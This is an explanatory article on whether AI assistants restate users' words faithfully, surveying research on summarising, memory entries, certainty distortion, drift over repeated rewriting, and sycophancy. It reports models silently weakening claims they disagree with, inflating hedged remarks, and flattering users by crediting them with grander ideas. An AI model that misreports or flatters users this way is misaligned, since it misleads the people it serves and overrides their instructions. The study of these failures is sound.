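# Keeping AI assistants faithful to what the user said

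## What it means to be faithful to a user's words

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models, which generate text, to converse with people and carry out tasks for them. They often restate what users tell them, such as when they repeat a request before starting on it, condense a long conversation so they can continue it, or keep notes about the user for later. An assistant is faithful to the user when these restatements agree with the user statement, meaning what the user typed or said in their own words. Faithfulness matters more now that assistants can send messages, book travel and edit files, because they act on their own version of the user's instructions, sometimes weeks after the user gave them.

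Suppose a user types in June, "I might look for a new job after the summer. Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to." The first sentence reports a possibility, with a hedge ("might") and a time ("after the summer"). The second is a side constraint, a standing instruction about how the assistant may do its work, which ends when the user tells the assistant to contact recruiters.

### The path of a statement

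The model receives the two sentences as a string of tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, defines a token as a small unit of text, such as a word or a piece of a word. The tokens enter the context window, which is all the text the model can draw on while it produces a response, including the response itself. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares the window to working memory and gives its capacity as up to a million tokens. Each new message is added to the earlier ones. While the conversation fits, the user's sentences stay in the window exactly as typed, but Anthropic warns that models recall material less accurately as the window fills.

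Every message also carries a speaker label, which technical documents call a role. The usual labels are "user", "assistant" and "system", the last for directions on how the model should behave. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, notes that some models mark the speaker with special tokens. According to its *Templates for Chat Models*, a language model reads a conversation as one linear sequence of tokens and has no built-in treatment of roles. The words "Don't contact any recruiters" don't identify the speaker, so the model depends on the marker in front of them. The application sets the label, and text labeled "user" may not come from the user, because OpenAI describes that role as covering both input from end users and any other data that a developer wants to give the model.

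The assistant usually first restates the user's instruction in its reply. For example, "Understood, I'll hold off on recruiters until you give the go-ahead" is a paraphrase, which puts the instruction in other words with the same intended meaning. The reply joins the original in the context window, so the model then has two versions of the instruction to draw on, one of which it wrote.

In a long conversation, the assistant may lose the user's original words. OpenAI's specification explains that ChatGPT truncates a conversation when it becomes too long for the model to process in full, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts the model still sees. Another remedy is compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version so that the assistant can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a method in which Claude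 summarizes the older messages, and developers can keep the most recent ones word for word. If the remark about recruiters is among the older messages, the assistant sees only what the summary says about it. The remark also becomes part of text the model wrote, no longer labeled as the user's.

Anthropic lets developers write their own instructions for the summary and suggests doing so when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. Someone has to notice the loss first, and the product's design can make that difficult. OpenAI offers developers a form of compaction that returns an encrypted item not intended for people to read, so a developer could not open it to see what happened to the recruiter instruction.

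An AI assistant can turn what a user says into a memory entry, a short text about the user that the system keeps for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined entries from the accounts of real ChatGPT users. One user had typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and the resulting entry was "User likes Nirvana." Users can ask ChatGPT to create an entry, but it also creates entries unprompted when a detail seems useful for the future.

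*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of stored information into formation, evolution and retrieval. During formation, the system extracts what seems likely to be useful rather than keeping the whole history verbatim. During evolution, it may merge stored entries that overlap, settle conflicts between entries and discard those that seem to have little value. During retrieval, it builds a query from the current situation, finds entries that seem relevant and places them in the context window of the new conversation.

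By October, then, the assistant may see the June statement only as one or two retrieved lines. When the user asks for help with a CV, a search on that request could easily return an entry about a possible new job and miss a separate entry about recruiters, because the request has more in common with the first. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, points out that a user's latest message is often a poor search query for the record the assistant needs. Du also describes memory as a loop, in which stored text shapes the assistant's decisions and those decisions shape what it stores next. One bad entry can therefore do damage long after the system wrote it.

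### Ways in which the statement can change

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists several errors an assistant can make when it writes to its memory. The summary may be too general, leave out crucial details or distort the original. These errors could change the remark about the job in the following ways.

| Error | Altered version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
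| Lost hedge | "The user will look for a new job after the summer." | A possibility has become a plan. |
| Lost time | "The user might look for a new job." | The search could begin today. |
| Lost side constraint | "The user might look for a new job after the summer." | The instruction about recruiters is missing. |
| Unsupported inference | "The user does not get on with their manager." | The user gave no reason for wanting to leave. |
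| Inflated interpretation | "A career change is the user's main goal this year." | A passing thought has gained scope and importance. |
| Misattribution | "The user asked for a list of recruiters to approach." | The assistant offered such a list; the user never requested one. |

A lost side constraint is the hardest of these to spot, because every word that remains is correct. Du imagines a user who tells an agent on the first day to "never call the production database directly". The order survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third, and the agent calls the database. The recruiter instruction can be lost in the same way, or only partly lost. "The user does not want to deal with recruiters" keeps the prohibition but turns a temporary hold into a lasting preference, so an assistant working from that version might stay silent in October, when the user would welcome a suggestion.

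An inference is a conclusion about the user that a statement suggests without stating. Some inferences are safe enough to make. For example, someone who speaks of "a new job" probably has one now. The entry about the manager is an error because nothing in the conversation supports it. An inflated interpretation starts from something the user did say but gives it more certainty, scope or importance than it had. A lost hedge is a small case of inflated interpretation, but it has its own row because deleting a single word can cause it.

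Misattribution assigns words to someone who did not say them, and it can undo a constraint that the assistant has otherwise preserved. Under OpenAI's specification, a later user instruction supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts, while the assistant's own messages carry no authority. If a summary records the assistant's offer to list recruiters as the user's request to contact them, that request appears to override the user's earlier ban on contacting recruiters. The assistant could then write to them while correctly applying its rules to a false record.

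Sorting thousands of restatements into such categories by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. The scores can be trusted only to the extent that they agree with human ratings. Dash and colleagues had a judge rate each memory entry on a five-point scale: "directly stated", "paraphrased/summarized", "logically inferred", "weakly supported" and "unsupported or contradicted". Two of the researchers also rated a sample as a check. The Nirvana entry counted as weakly supported, since a person can ask for similar bands without liking the original. Another user had asked for cheap meals that would give more energy through the day, and the judge rated the resulting entry, a wish to improve energy levels by adjusting diet, as logically inferred.

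A scale of this kind tests whether an entry follows from the conversation, so it detects additions much better than omissions. For example, the version in the table that lacks the recruiter instruction would score high because it follows from what the user typed.

### Words, meaning and intention

A restatement can be faithful to the user's exact words, to their meaning, or to the user's intent. Faithfulness to meaning allows paraphrase. Intent is the purpose behind the statement, and it may include things the user never said. A restatement can usually meet all three standards, but sometimes it meets one and fails another.

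A user's exact words can become unclear out of context. If a note says only "after the summer," a reader the following February can't tell which summer the user meant. Adding the year changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Pronouns cause the same problem, since a reader who finds "until I tell you to" in a summary with no speaker label can't tell who "I" and "you" are. A verbatim copy therefore needs a date and a speaker label.

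A user's exact words can also misstate what they want. OpenAI's specification mentions a user forgetting a "not". If the person in the example had typed "Do contact any recruiters until I tell you to", an exact copy would preserve the opposite of what they meant. The odd phrasing hints at the mistake, and OpenAI wants the assistant to lean towards asking for confirmation before it does anything with serious consequences.

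An instruction's meaning can differ from the user's intention in less obvious ways. The user may want to keep the job search from an employer. An assistant that marked the user's public profile as open to offers would then defeat the purpose of the instruction without breaching it, since a profile is not a recruiter. To serve the intention here, the assistant has to do less than the words permit. But an assistant can just as easily appeal to intention to justify doing more. It might reason that the user wants a good job, that good openings go early, and that a discreet note to a recruiter in July would therefore help. OpenAI's specification rules this out. It requires the assistant to weigh the underlying intent and context along with the literal wording, and never to pursue goals in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, if a user is having difficulties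 with a peer, the assistant may suggest how to approach the peer but must never message the peer on its own initiative.

An assistant has to interpret a request in order to help with it, so faithfulness takes more than copying the user's words exactly, even though copying would prevent most of the errors in the table. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from, and a single word would be too literal an answer. Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want the content rewritten. Sometimes the user gives no instruction to copy, and just pastes in an error message, hoping for an explanation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* extends the point to assistants that act in the world, which have to fill in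 the details of incomplete instructions while keeping side effects under control.

The remark about recruiters leaves much unclear, such as whether a hiring manager at another firm counts as a recruiter, or whether politely refusing a recruiter who writes first counts as "contact". Preserving the user's exact words doesn't answer either question. Both companies want the assistant to ask when the uncertainty is real, and Anthropic also warns against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

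An interpretation becomes dangerous when it replaces what the user said. An assistant may reasonably guess that this user is being discreet, and so take extra care. But if it stores "The user is hiding a job search from their employer", every later conversation will start from that guess, and the assistant will not be able to recover the two sentences that prompted it. If the entry instead quotes those sentences and marks the rest as a guess, the assistant can be just as careful, and the user can correct the guess if it is wrong.

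### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

Faithfulness to the user is also different from factual accuracy, and a restatement can fail at either one alone. Lin and colleagues, following earlier surveys of errors in language models, distinguish faithfulness errors, which depart from the user's input, from factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts.

Suppose the user adds, "My contract says I have to give six months' notice", when the contract says three. "The user says that their contract requires six months' notice" faithfully reports a false belief. "The user's contract requires three months' notice" is accurate about the contract but misreports what the user said, and it hides the misunderstanding that the user most needs to hear about. "The contract requires six months' notice" leaves out "the user says" and so presents an unchecked belief as fact. The assistant should record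 the belief as the user's and openly point out the discrepancy. How to respond to a mistaken premise is a separate question, on which OpenAI clarified its guidance in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

A user who says "I might look for a new job" is describing their own state of mind, on which they are the authority. A later restatement can be checked only against the conversation itself or by asking the user again. If the user says this in June, then decides in August to stay put and never mentions it, the June entry is still faithful to what the user said, but it gives a false picture of what the user wants in October.

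## How paraphrase changes meaning and certainty

A paraphrase can keep the subject of a statement and still change how sure it sounds, as when the remark about a new job loses its "might". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models do this. Their test sentences came from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports, where writers choose their hedges carefully because readers act on them. None came from a person talking to an assistant, so the results are only indirect evidence about user statements.

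### Measuring a change in certainty

Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The certainty difference between a source text and a model's output is then

δ = c(output) − c(source).

A positive δ means the output sounds surer than the source, and a negative δ means it sounds less sure. Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion as the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. If a model rewrites 100 sentences and makes 30 of them surer and 15 less sure, its certainty distortion is 45%. The measure ignores the size of each change, so a move from "may" to "probably" counts the same as one from "may" to "certainly".

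No one can measure c(x) directly. Belem and colleagues first tried existing classifiers that score one sentence at a time, but these gave high scores to nearly everything. One scored a finding with the verb "suggested" at 0.997 and a version with "strongly support" at 0.999. The researchers therefore estimated δ by comparing the two texts. They showed both to an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled "Text A" and "Text B", without revealing which was the original, and asked which one expressed its main finding more confidently. The judge chose from five answers, with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. Because the order of the texts can bias such judges, the researchers asked about every pair twice, swapping the order. When the two answers agreed on the direction but differed in strength, they kept the weaker one. When the answers pointed in opposite directions, they counted the pair as a tie.

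To check the judge, 129 annotators rated 240 of the pairs. They often disagreed about whether certainty had changed. Their agreement was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Because there was no single right answer, the researchers compared the judge with the annotators' average rating. The judge's rank correlation with that average was 0.47, while a typical annotator's correlation with the average of the others was 0.34. The judge is therefore a fair substitute for a group of readers.

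The judge also reports some changes that aren't there. In an early test with a simpler prompt, it detected 99 of 100 deliberate reductions in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases, but it reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain. Some of the smaller shifts in the results below are probably false positives like these.

### How often certainty changes, and in which direction

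Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings, once as a paraphrase and once as a sentence for *The New York Times*. They also rewrote 800 radiology sentences, once as a paraphrase and once in simpler language. The table shows the certainty distortion in per cent.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
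| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Even when simply asked to paraphrase a scientific finding, every model changed the finding's certainty in more than a third of cases. Rewriting findings as news changed their certainty more often, partly because journalists favour firm verbs such as "discovered". But that preference can't fully explain the result, because news sentences written by people about the same findings changed the certainty in only 23.9% of cases.

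Most of these changes are slight. When the researchers counted only the pairs in which the judge found one text "clearly" more confident, distortion in the news task fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. But even a slight change can matter to a user. Gemini changed a claim that parents' happiness "may be" strongest at the first birth to say that it "is" strongest, and the same substitution would turn the remark about a new job into a decision.

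Models paraphrased radiology sentences more faithfully than scientific ones. Belem and colleagues suggest that this is because a model's training data contains many general scientific claims, so the model falls back on familiar wording, whereas it has no prior knowledge of a particular patient. It also has no prior knowledge of a user's own plans, so the lower error rates for radiology may be the better guide to assistants, though nobody has tested this.

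Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, usually 1.5 to 2 times as often. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama on scientific text, which raised and lowered it about equally often, and Llama on radiology text, which lowered it more often. Among the most tentative quarter of the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50 to 75% of cases. Among the most confident quarter, the same models lowered it in 20 to 50%. Some difference is expected because tentative sentences have more room to gain certainty and confident ones to lose it, but the two groups were the same size, so this alone would not explain why increases were more common.

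Shortening explains part of the added certainty, because a model that trims a sentence can drop "the evidence suggests that" while keeping the claim. Shorter outputs did sound more certain on average. But among news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised the certainty in roughly 45 to 55% of cases by replacing cautious words with firmer ones.

The shift towards greater certainty was stronger when the models rewrote or summarised whole scientific abstracts. Between 15.0% and 24.8% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. The rate was only 2 to 5% for full radiology reports. Belem and colleagues call these figures initial evidence because they had not checked the document-level judge against human ratings.

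### Instructions, decoding and model size

The simplest remedy is to ask for faithfulness. The researchers added three instructions to the scientific tasks, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (invent content), and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The last instruction also brought increases and decreases in certainty close to balance.

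Even when overstatements and understatements balance out across thousands of sentences, an assistant may still overstate or understate what an individual user said. Understating can do as much harm as overstating. If an assistant restates "Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to" as "You'd rather not deal with recruiters yet", it has softened an order into a preference, which is easier to override.

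Greedy decoding, another possible remedy, increased distortion by 9 to 20% across the models, mostly through additional increases in certainty. Under greedy decoding, a model always picks the most likely token instead of choosing at random among the likely ones. The most likely wording is evidently often more certain than the source.

Larger models were not reliably more faithful. On news rewriting, distortion was 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.7% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, but it was 46.1% for GPT-5.4, slightly higher than for its nano version. On radiology paraphrases, the mid-sized GPT-5.4 mini had the best result, 11.1%. That model was also the judge, which could have biased the results towards its own phrasing, but a separate classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order.

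### Rewriting a rewrite

An assistant may restate the same remark in a reply, then in a summary, then in a memory entry. To test whether errors build up, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output for five passes and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first pass and then levelled off, but in the radiology sentences certainty kept rising. One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions", then became "may be present" and finally "are present". Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one pass and 40% after five.

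If each pass independently raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences that had not yet risen, and no sentence came back down, about 67% would have risen after five passes (1 − 0.8⁵). The observed figure was 40%. The first pass raised 20% of the sentences, so the four later passes together raised a quarter of the remaining 80%, or about 7% of the not-yet-raised sentences per pass.

The sentence-by-sentence record shows little evidence that the model corrects its earlier errors. Once a radiology sentence had become more certain than the original, it rarely went back. A more likely explanation for the gap is that some sentences had less room to become more certain. The researchers had deliberately chosen half of them because they already sounded certain, and a sentence like "The right lung is clear" has no hedge to lose. Suppose that only the other half could become more certain. An overall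 rate of 20% per pass would then mean 40% within that half. After five passes, 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of that half would have become more certain, which is 46% of all the sentences. The assumption is a simplification, but it shows that differences between sentences can account for most of the gap without any self-correction. A model may also change less when it rewrites its own output, because that text is already in the wording it tends to produce.

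The 40% figure therefore shows that the first-pass rate can't be compounded as if it were constant. Later passes still carry risk, because the share was still rising at the fifth. The figure probably understates the risk to a hedged remark such as "I might look for a new job", since the average includes many sentences with no hedge to lose. It also counts a sentence only once, however much its certainty has risen. But it may overstate the risk in a short conversation, where the assistant can still see what the user typed, because each pass in the experiment used only the previous version.

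Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had earlier tested much longer chains, in which small open models translated English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. Llama 3.1 8B translated it into Thai and back. By the tenth round the fine had gone to a bus, and by the hundredth a small car was receiving compensation after a collision with a rock.

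The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the language. On news articles, Llama's factual score, measured from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.004 per round when it translated through French and 0.018 through Thai. A smaller experiment is closer to what assistants do because it used rephrasing in English, which avoids the errors that translation introduces. The researchers asked models to rephrase 30 news articles repeatedly while preserving their full meaning, and factual accuracy was still declining at the hundredth round.

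Mohamed and colleagues also found that reducing randomness helped. With almost no randomness, factual accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds of translation and then held steady. This seems to contradict the result on greedy decoding, but the two may be compatible because that result concerns tone rather than facts. A model that always takes the most likely wording may soon settle on one version and repeat it, and that version can preserve the facts while expressing too much certainty.

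Stricter prompts preserved more of the content in the translation chains. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a later audit of experiments that simulate human societies with language models, reports a rerun of another team's rumour chain, in which 15 agents pass a message along. The original prompt told each agent to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When the auditors removed that phrase, the message's similarity to the original fell significantly faster. When they instead told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible, the decline did not differ significantly from the one with no instruction, but the result (P = 0.079) is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to treat the two conditions as equal.

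The auditors wanted to know whether such chains behave like human gossip. Their result means that testing an assistant with a prompt that demands accuracy can overstate how faithful it is without that demand. The audit could also easily have missed a dropped "might", because its measure was coarse. Belem and colleagues found that scores for similarity of meaning stayed high even when certainty had changed.

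Drift can also happen in sudden jumps. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found this in work files such as accounts, recipes and computer code. The researchers gave 19 models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them back. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. The researchers extended the test to 100 edits for four GPT models, and the losses did not level off for any of them.

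About 80% of the loss came from occasional steps that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points out of 100. Between those failures, the models often reproduced the files almost perfectly, so high early scores did not reliably predict high later ones. After two edits, GPT-5 scored 91.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1, but after 20 they scored 48.3 and 64.1. The strongest models also tended to corrupt content, while weaker ones tended to delete it. A wrong entry is probably harder to notice than a missing one.

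The 25% figure does not estimate the chance that an assistant will lose a user's instruction. Length mattered a great deal. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents ten times as long, and a typical instruction is far shorter than either. The models are also improving fast. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5. The uneven pattern of failure is more likely to carry over to instructions, so an assistant that has restated an instruction correctly four times may still garble it the fifth time.

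### When the model disagrees with the text

Most of the sentences in these experiments gave a model no reason to object. Users also say things that models have learned to treat as false or harmful, and the way developers train a model appears to affect how faithfully it reports them. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models silently change such claims. They built 940 pairs of documents in the style of an institutional report. The documents in each pair differed only in the central claim, which agreed with what models generally believe in one version and conflicted with it in the other. The researchers then asked 22 versions of various models to summarise the documents, and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer.

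The main measure, the FaithGap, is the percentage of faithful summaries for the agreeable claims minus the percentage for the conflicting ones. A model whose faithfulness didn't depend on its own view would score zero. All 22 versions scored between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with 66.7% of its summaries of conflicting claims being faithful. Larger models often had larger gaps than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the gap was 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 7.2 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

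To find where the gap comes from, Zahraei and colleagues compared copies of the same model saved at successive stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization, which usually follows, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The gap for Tulu 3 70B, an open model, was 4.2 points after the first stage and 31.2 after the second. On safety-related topics, the share of its summaries that stated the opposite of the source without flagging the change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

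Safety training, in which developers teach a model to avoid spreading harmful content, explains some of the problem on safety topics but little of the overall gap. Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the safety examples. After the preference stage, the model trained without them was 7.5 points more faithful on safety topics. But the overall gap fell only from 21.8 points to 20.2, partly because the model became slightly less faithful on topics such as mathematics. Changing the preference pairs had a much larger effect. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs so that the faithful summary of a conflicting claim was the better answer, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. This is good evidence that the choice of training examples causes much of the gap, though it doesn't show that preference optimization itself does.

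Telling models to be faithful helped most of them but made 5 of 15 worse. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a sensitive claim in full and then added a disclaimer, which is close to the ideal way to handle a user's mistaken belief. The instruction ruled out these disclaimers by forbidding any added opinion or judgement, and the model's faithfulness on sensitive topics dropped by 26.3 points.

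Few users present their claims as the findings of large studies, as the constructed documents do. The researchers therefore also tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. The posts are informal, so they are closer to user statements, although they were public and not addressed to an assistant. When asked directly for a summary, the models were unfaithful in 37.2 to 45.7% of cases. Unfaithful responses nearly always weakened the claim, and only 2 of all 4,592 responses reversed it.

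A model can make tentative claims sound more certain and also soften claims it rejects. Both errors can happen because they concern different material. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's own belief about a scientific finding and how its certainty changed, but their study included few findings that a model would have judged false or dangerous. Zahraei and colleagues found little unfaithfulness on moral and political questions where a model has no confident belief. By that reasoning, a model is more likely to make "I might look for a new job" sound too certain and to weaken "I've stopped taking the tablets because they were causing the illness."

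### Edits to people's own writing

The most direct evidence on what models do to people's own words comes from editing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay by hand. To compare the models' revisions with the students' own, the researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to making minimal edits or correcting only the grammar.

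One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Claude Haiku was asked only to correct the grammar, but it changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses what the student wrote and no longer supports the conclusion. It also deleted the hedge "perhaps" and added an opinion that was not in the draft, that the country should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

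Abdulhai and colleagues converted each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content near one another. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were asked for minimal edits or grammar edits. The models' minimal edits also cut pronoun use by 31 to 56%, which matters for user statements because "I" and "you" show who wants what from whom.

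These results don't show how often an edit changed what an essay argued. Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, and the researchers picked the examples for illustration. The expert comments also invited changes of substance, which may have led the models to change more than grammar. But the models also drifted without the comments, and on some measures they drifted further.

The researchers also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Those who had it write much of the text produced neutral essays 68.9% more often than the people who had no model, according to an LLM judge. This is weaker evidence about paraphrase, because participants decided how heavily to use the model, so the heavy users may have held milder opinions to begin with, and many had no earlier draft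 for the model to distort. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the people who wrote unaided did, but they were about as satisfied with them, so a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that a restatement is faithful.

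## Reading more into a statement than the user put there

Besides making a remark sound firmer, an assistant can add content to it. Some additions are reasonable, because people leave out what they expect a listener to work out. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a test for separating what a speaker says from what they imply. Speakers can cancel an implication without contradicting themselves, but they can't cancel what they said.

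### What the user said and what the user implied

A listener who hears "I might look for a new job after the summer" may gather that the user is unhappy at work. But the user could add "though I like the one I have" without contradiction, so the unhappiness is only implied. Similarly, "Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to" suggests that the user will eventually give the go-ahead, but the user could add "and I may never tell you to". The user couldn't cancel the ban itself this way, because "Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to, but you needn't wait for me to tell you" is contradictory.

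Strictly, "I might look for a new job" means only that a job search is possible, but the listener also infers that the user hasn't decided. The user could cancel that implication too, by adding "In fact, I've made up my mind." But only the speaker can cancel an implication, and an assistant that records "The user will look for a new job" has done so on the user's behalf. Grice's test therefore shows which parts of a reading depend on context, but not which of them are true or which an assistant may drop.

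Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether models separate what a speaker says from what the speaker implies when the implications turn out to be false. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 followed written instructions from two speakers to build structures from coloured blocks. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. For example, a speaker might ask for a stack of three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" to the left of it, which suggests that those should also be blue. Such assumptions were always right for one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, but wrong in 8 of the 12 cases for the other, Literal Lisa. After every attempt, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 4 and then saw the intended structure, so it could learn which speaker's implications to trust.

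When the instructions were complete, all three models built more than 95% of the structures correctly and gave confidence ratings close to 4 with both speakers, so they still relied on what Lisa literally said. When something was missing, average confidence was lower with Lisa than with Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and only 0.1 for Claude. GPT-5.1 followed the natural assumption for 98% of Pia's incomplete instructions and 79% of Lisa's. Claude followed it 92.4% of the time with both speakers, despite the corrections.

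When later asked to compare the speakers, the models reported that Lisa had left out more information than Pia, though both had left out the same amount. The models may have counted details they guessed correctly as details Pia had given. If so, an assistant is most likely to later attribute an inference to the user when that inference has caused no trouble. An assistant also has less chance to learn than these models did, since nobody shows it the intended answer after each guess.

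### Inflation in real conversations

The most detailed evidence of how chatbots inflate a user's words comes from people this may have harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. Some users answered a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people with such experiences, and journalists referred a few. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a user's belief that they had invented faster-than-light travel.

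The team read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes for what users and chatbots did, and refined them to 28. The model Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each code fitted every message, with the three preceding messages as context. By its scoring, the chatbots summarised what the user had just said in 36.3% of their messages and gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5%. Both figures are averages across users, so the longest logs don't dominate them.

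To check the model, the researchers rated 560 messages. Agreement between the model and the majority of human raters was 0.566 out of 1 overall, but much worse for these two codes. People confirmed only 4 of the 13 messages the model marked as grand significance and 3 of the 9 it marked as summaries. If the same shares held throughout the logs, both rates would fall to about 12%. The samples are too small to establish the true rates, but they suggest that the published ones are too high. The human raters also disagreed with one another about grand significance; their agreement was only 0.167.

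When one user recalled a discussion of whether an AI's inability to feel stillness could rule out sentience, a chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". Another chatbot praised "the architectural shift you've just articulated" as the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". With the words "you've just articulated", it credited the user with a larger claim than the user had made. Such a reply stays in the context window, where the next reply can build on it.

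Moore and colleagues describe this mixture of rephrasing, extending and praising as a common pattern, but didn't count how often it occurs. Their code for summaries excludes messages that add significantly to what the user said, so the 36.3% doesn't measure it either. The study also can't show how often inflation happens to users in general, because the researchers selected the logs for harm and had no comparison group. Most of the replies whose model they could identify came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

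### Agreement as a cause of inflation

Moore and colleagues group the codes for summaries and grand significance under sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user. Researchers often trace sycophancy to training on human preferences, since people tend to prefer answers that affirm them. A sycophantic model could exaggerate the user's idea by praising it, or accept the user's claim and then state it as fact rather than as something the user thinks.

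An assistant that knows more about its user often agrees with them more. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from an online forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile based on those conversations. The table gives the sycophancy rate without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

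| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

A short profile therefore had a larger effect than the full conversations in three of the five models. This may be partly because the prompt that came with the profile told the model to personalise its answer. Length alone also matters for some models. Unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

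Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found a similar contrast with three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They generated conversations in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief, and then asked a question on which that belief would mislead. Let y₀ be the model's answer without any context, y its answer with context, a the correct answer and b the answer that the user's belief favours. Their measure is

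sycophancy = P(y = b | y₀ = a),

the share of questions the model gets right by itself but answers the user's way once it has the context. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so in 5.7% of cases when it had the full conversation. With extracted memories the figure was 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. On science questions the rise was small, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the increase to the systems extracting mainly short statements from the user's turns, so they often keep the user's belief without the assistant's objection. Making the assistant more critical in the original conversation barely changed the result for Mem0 (from 43.7% to 42.1% on moral questions), but it lowered the figure for Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's side, from 24.8% to 15.7%.

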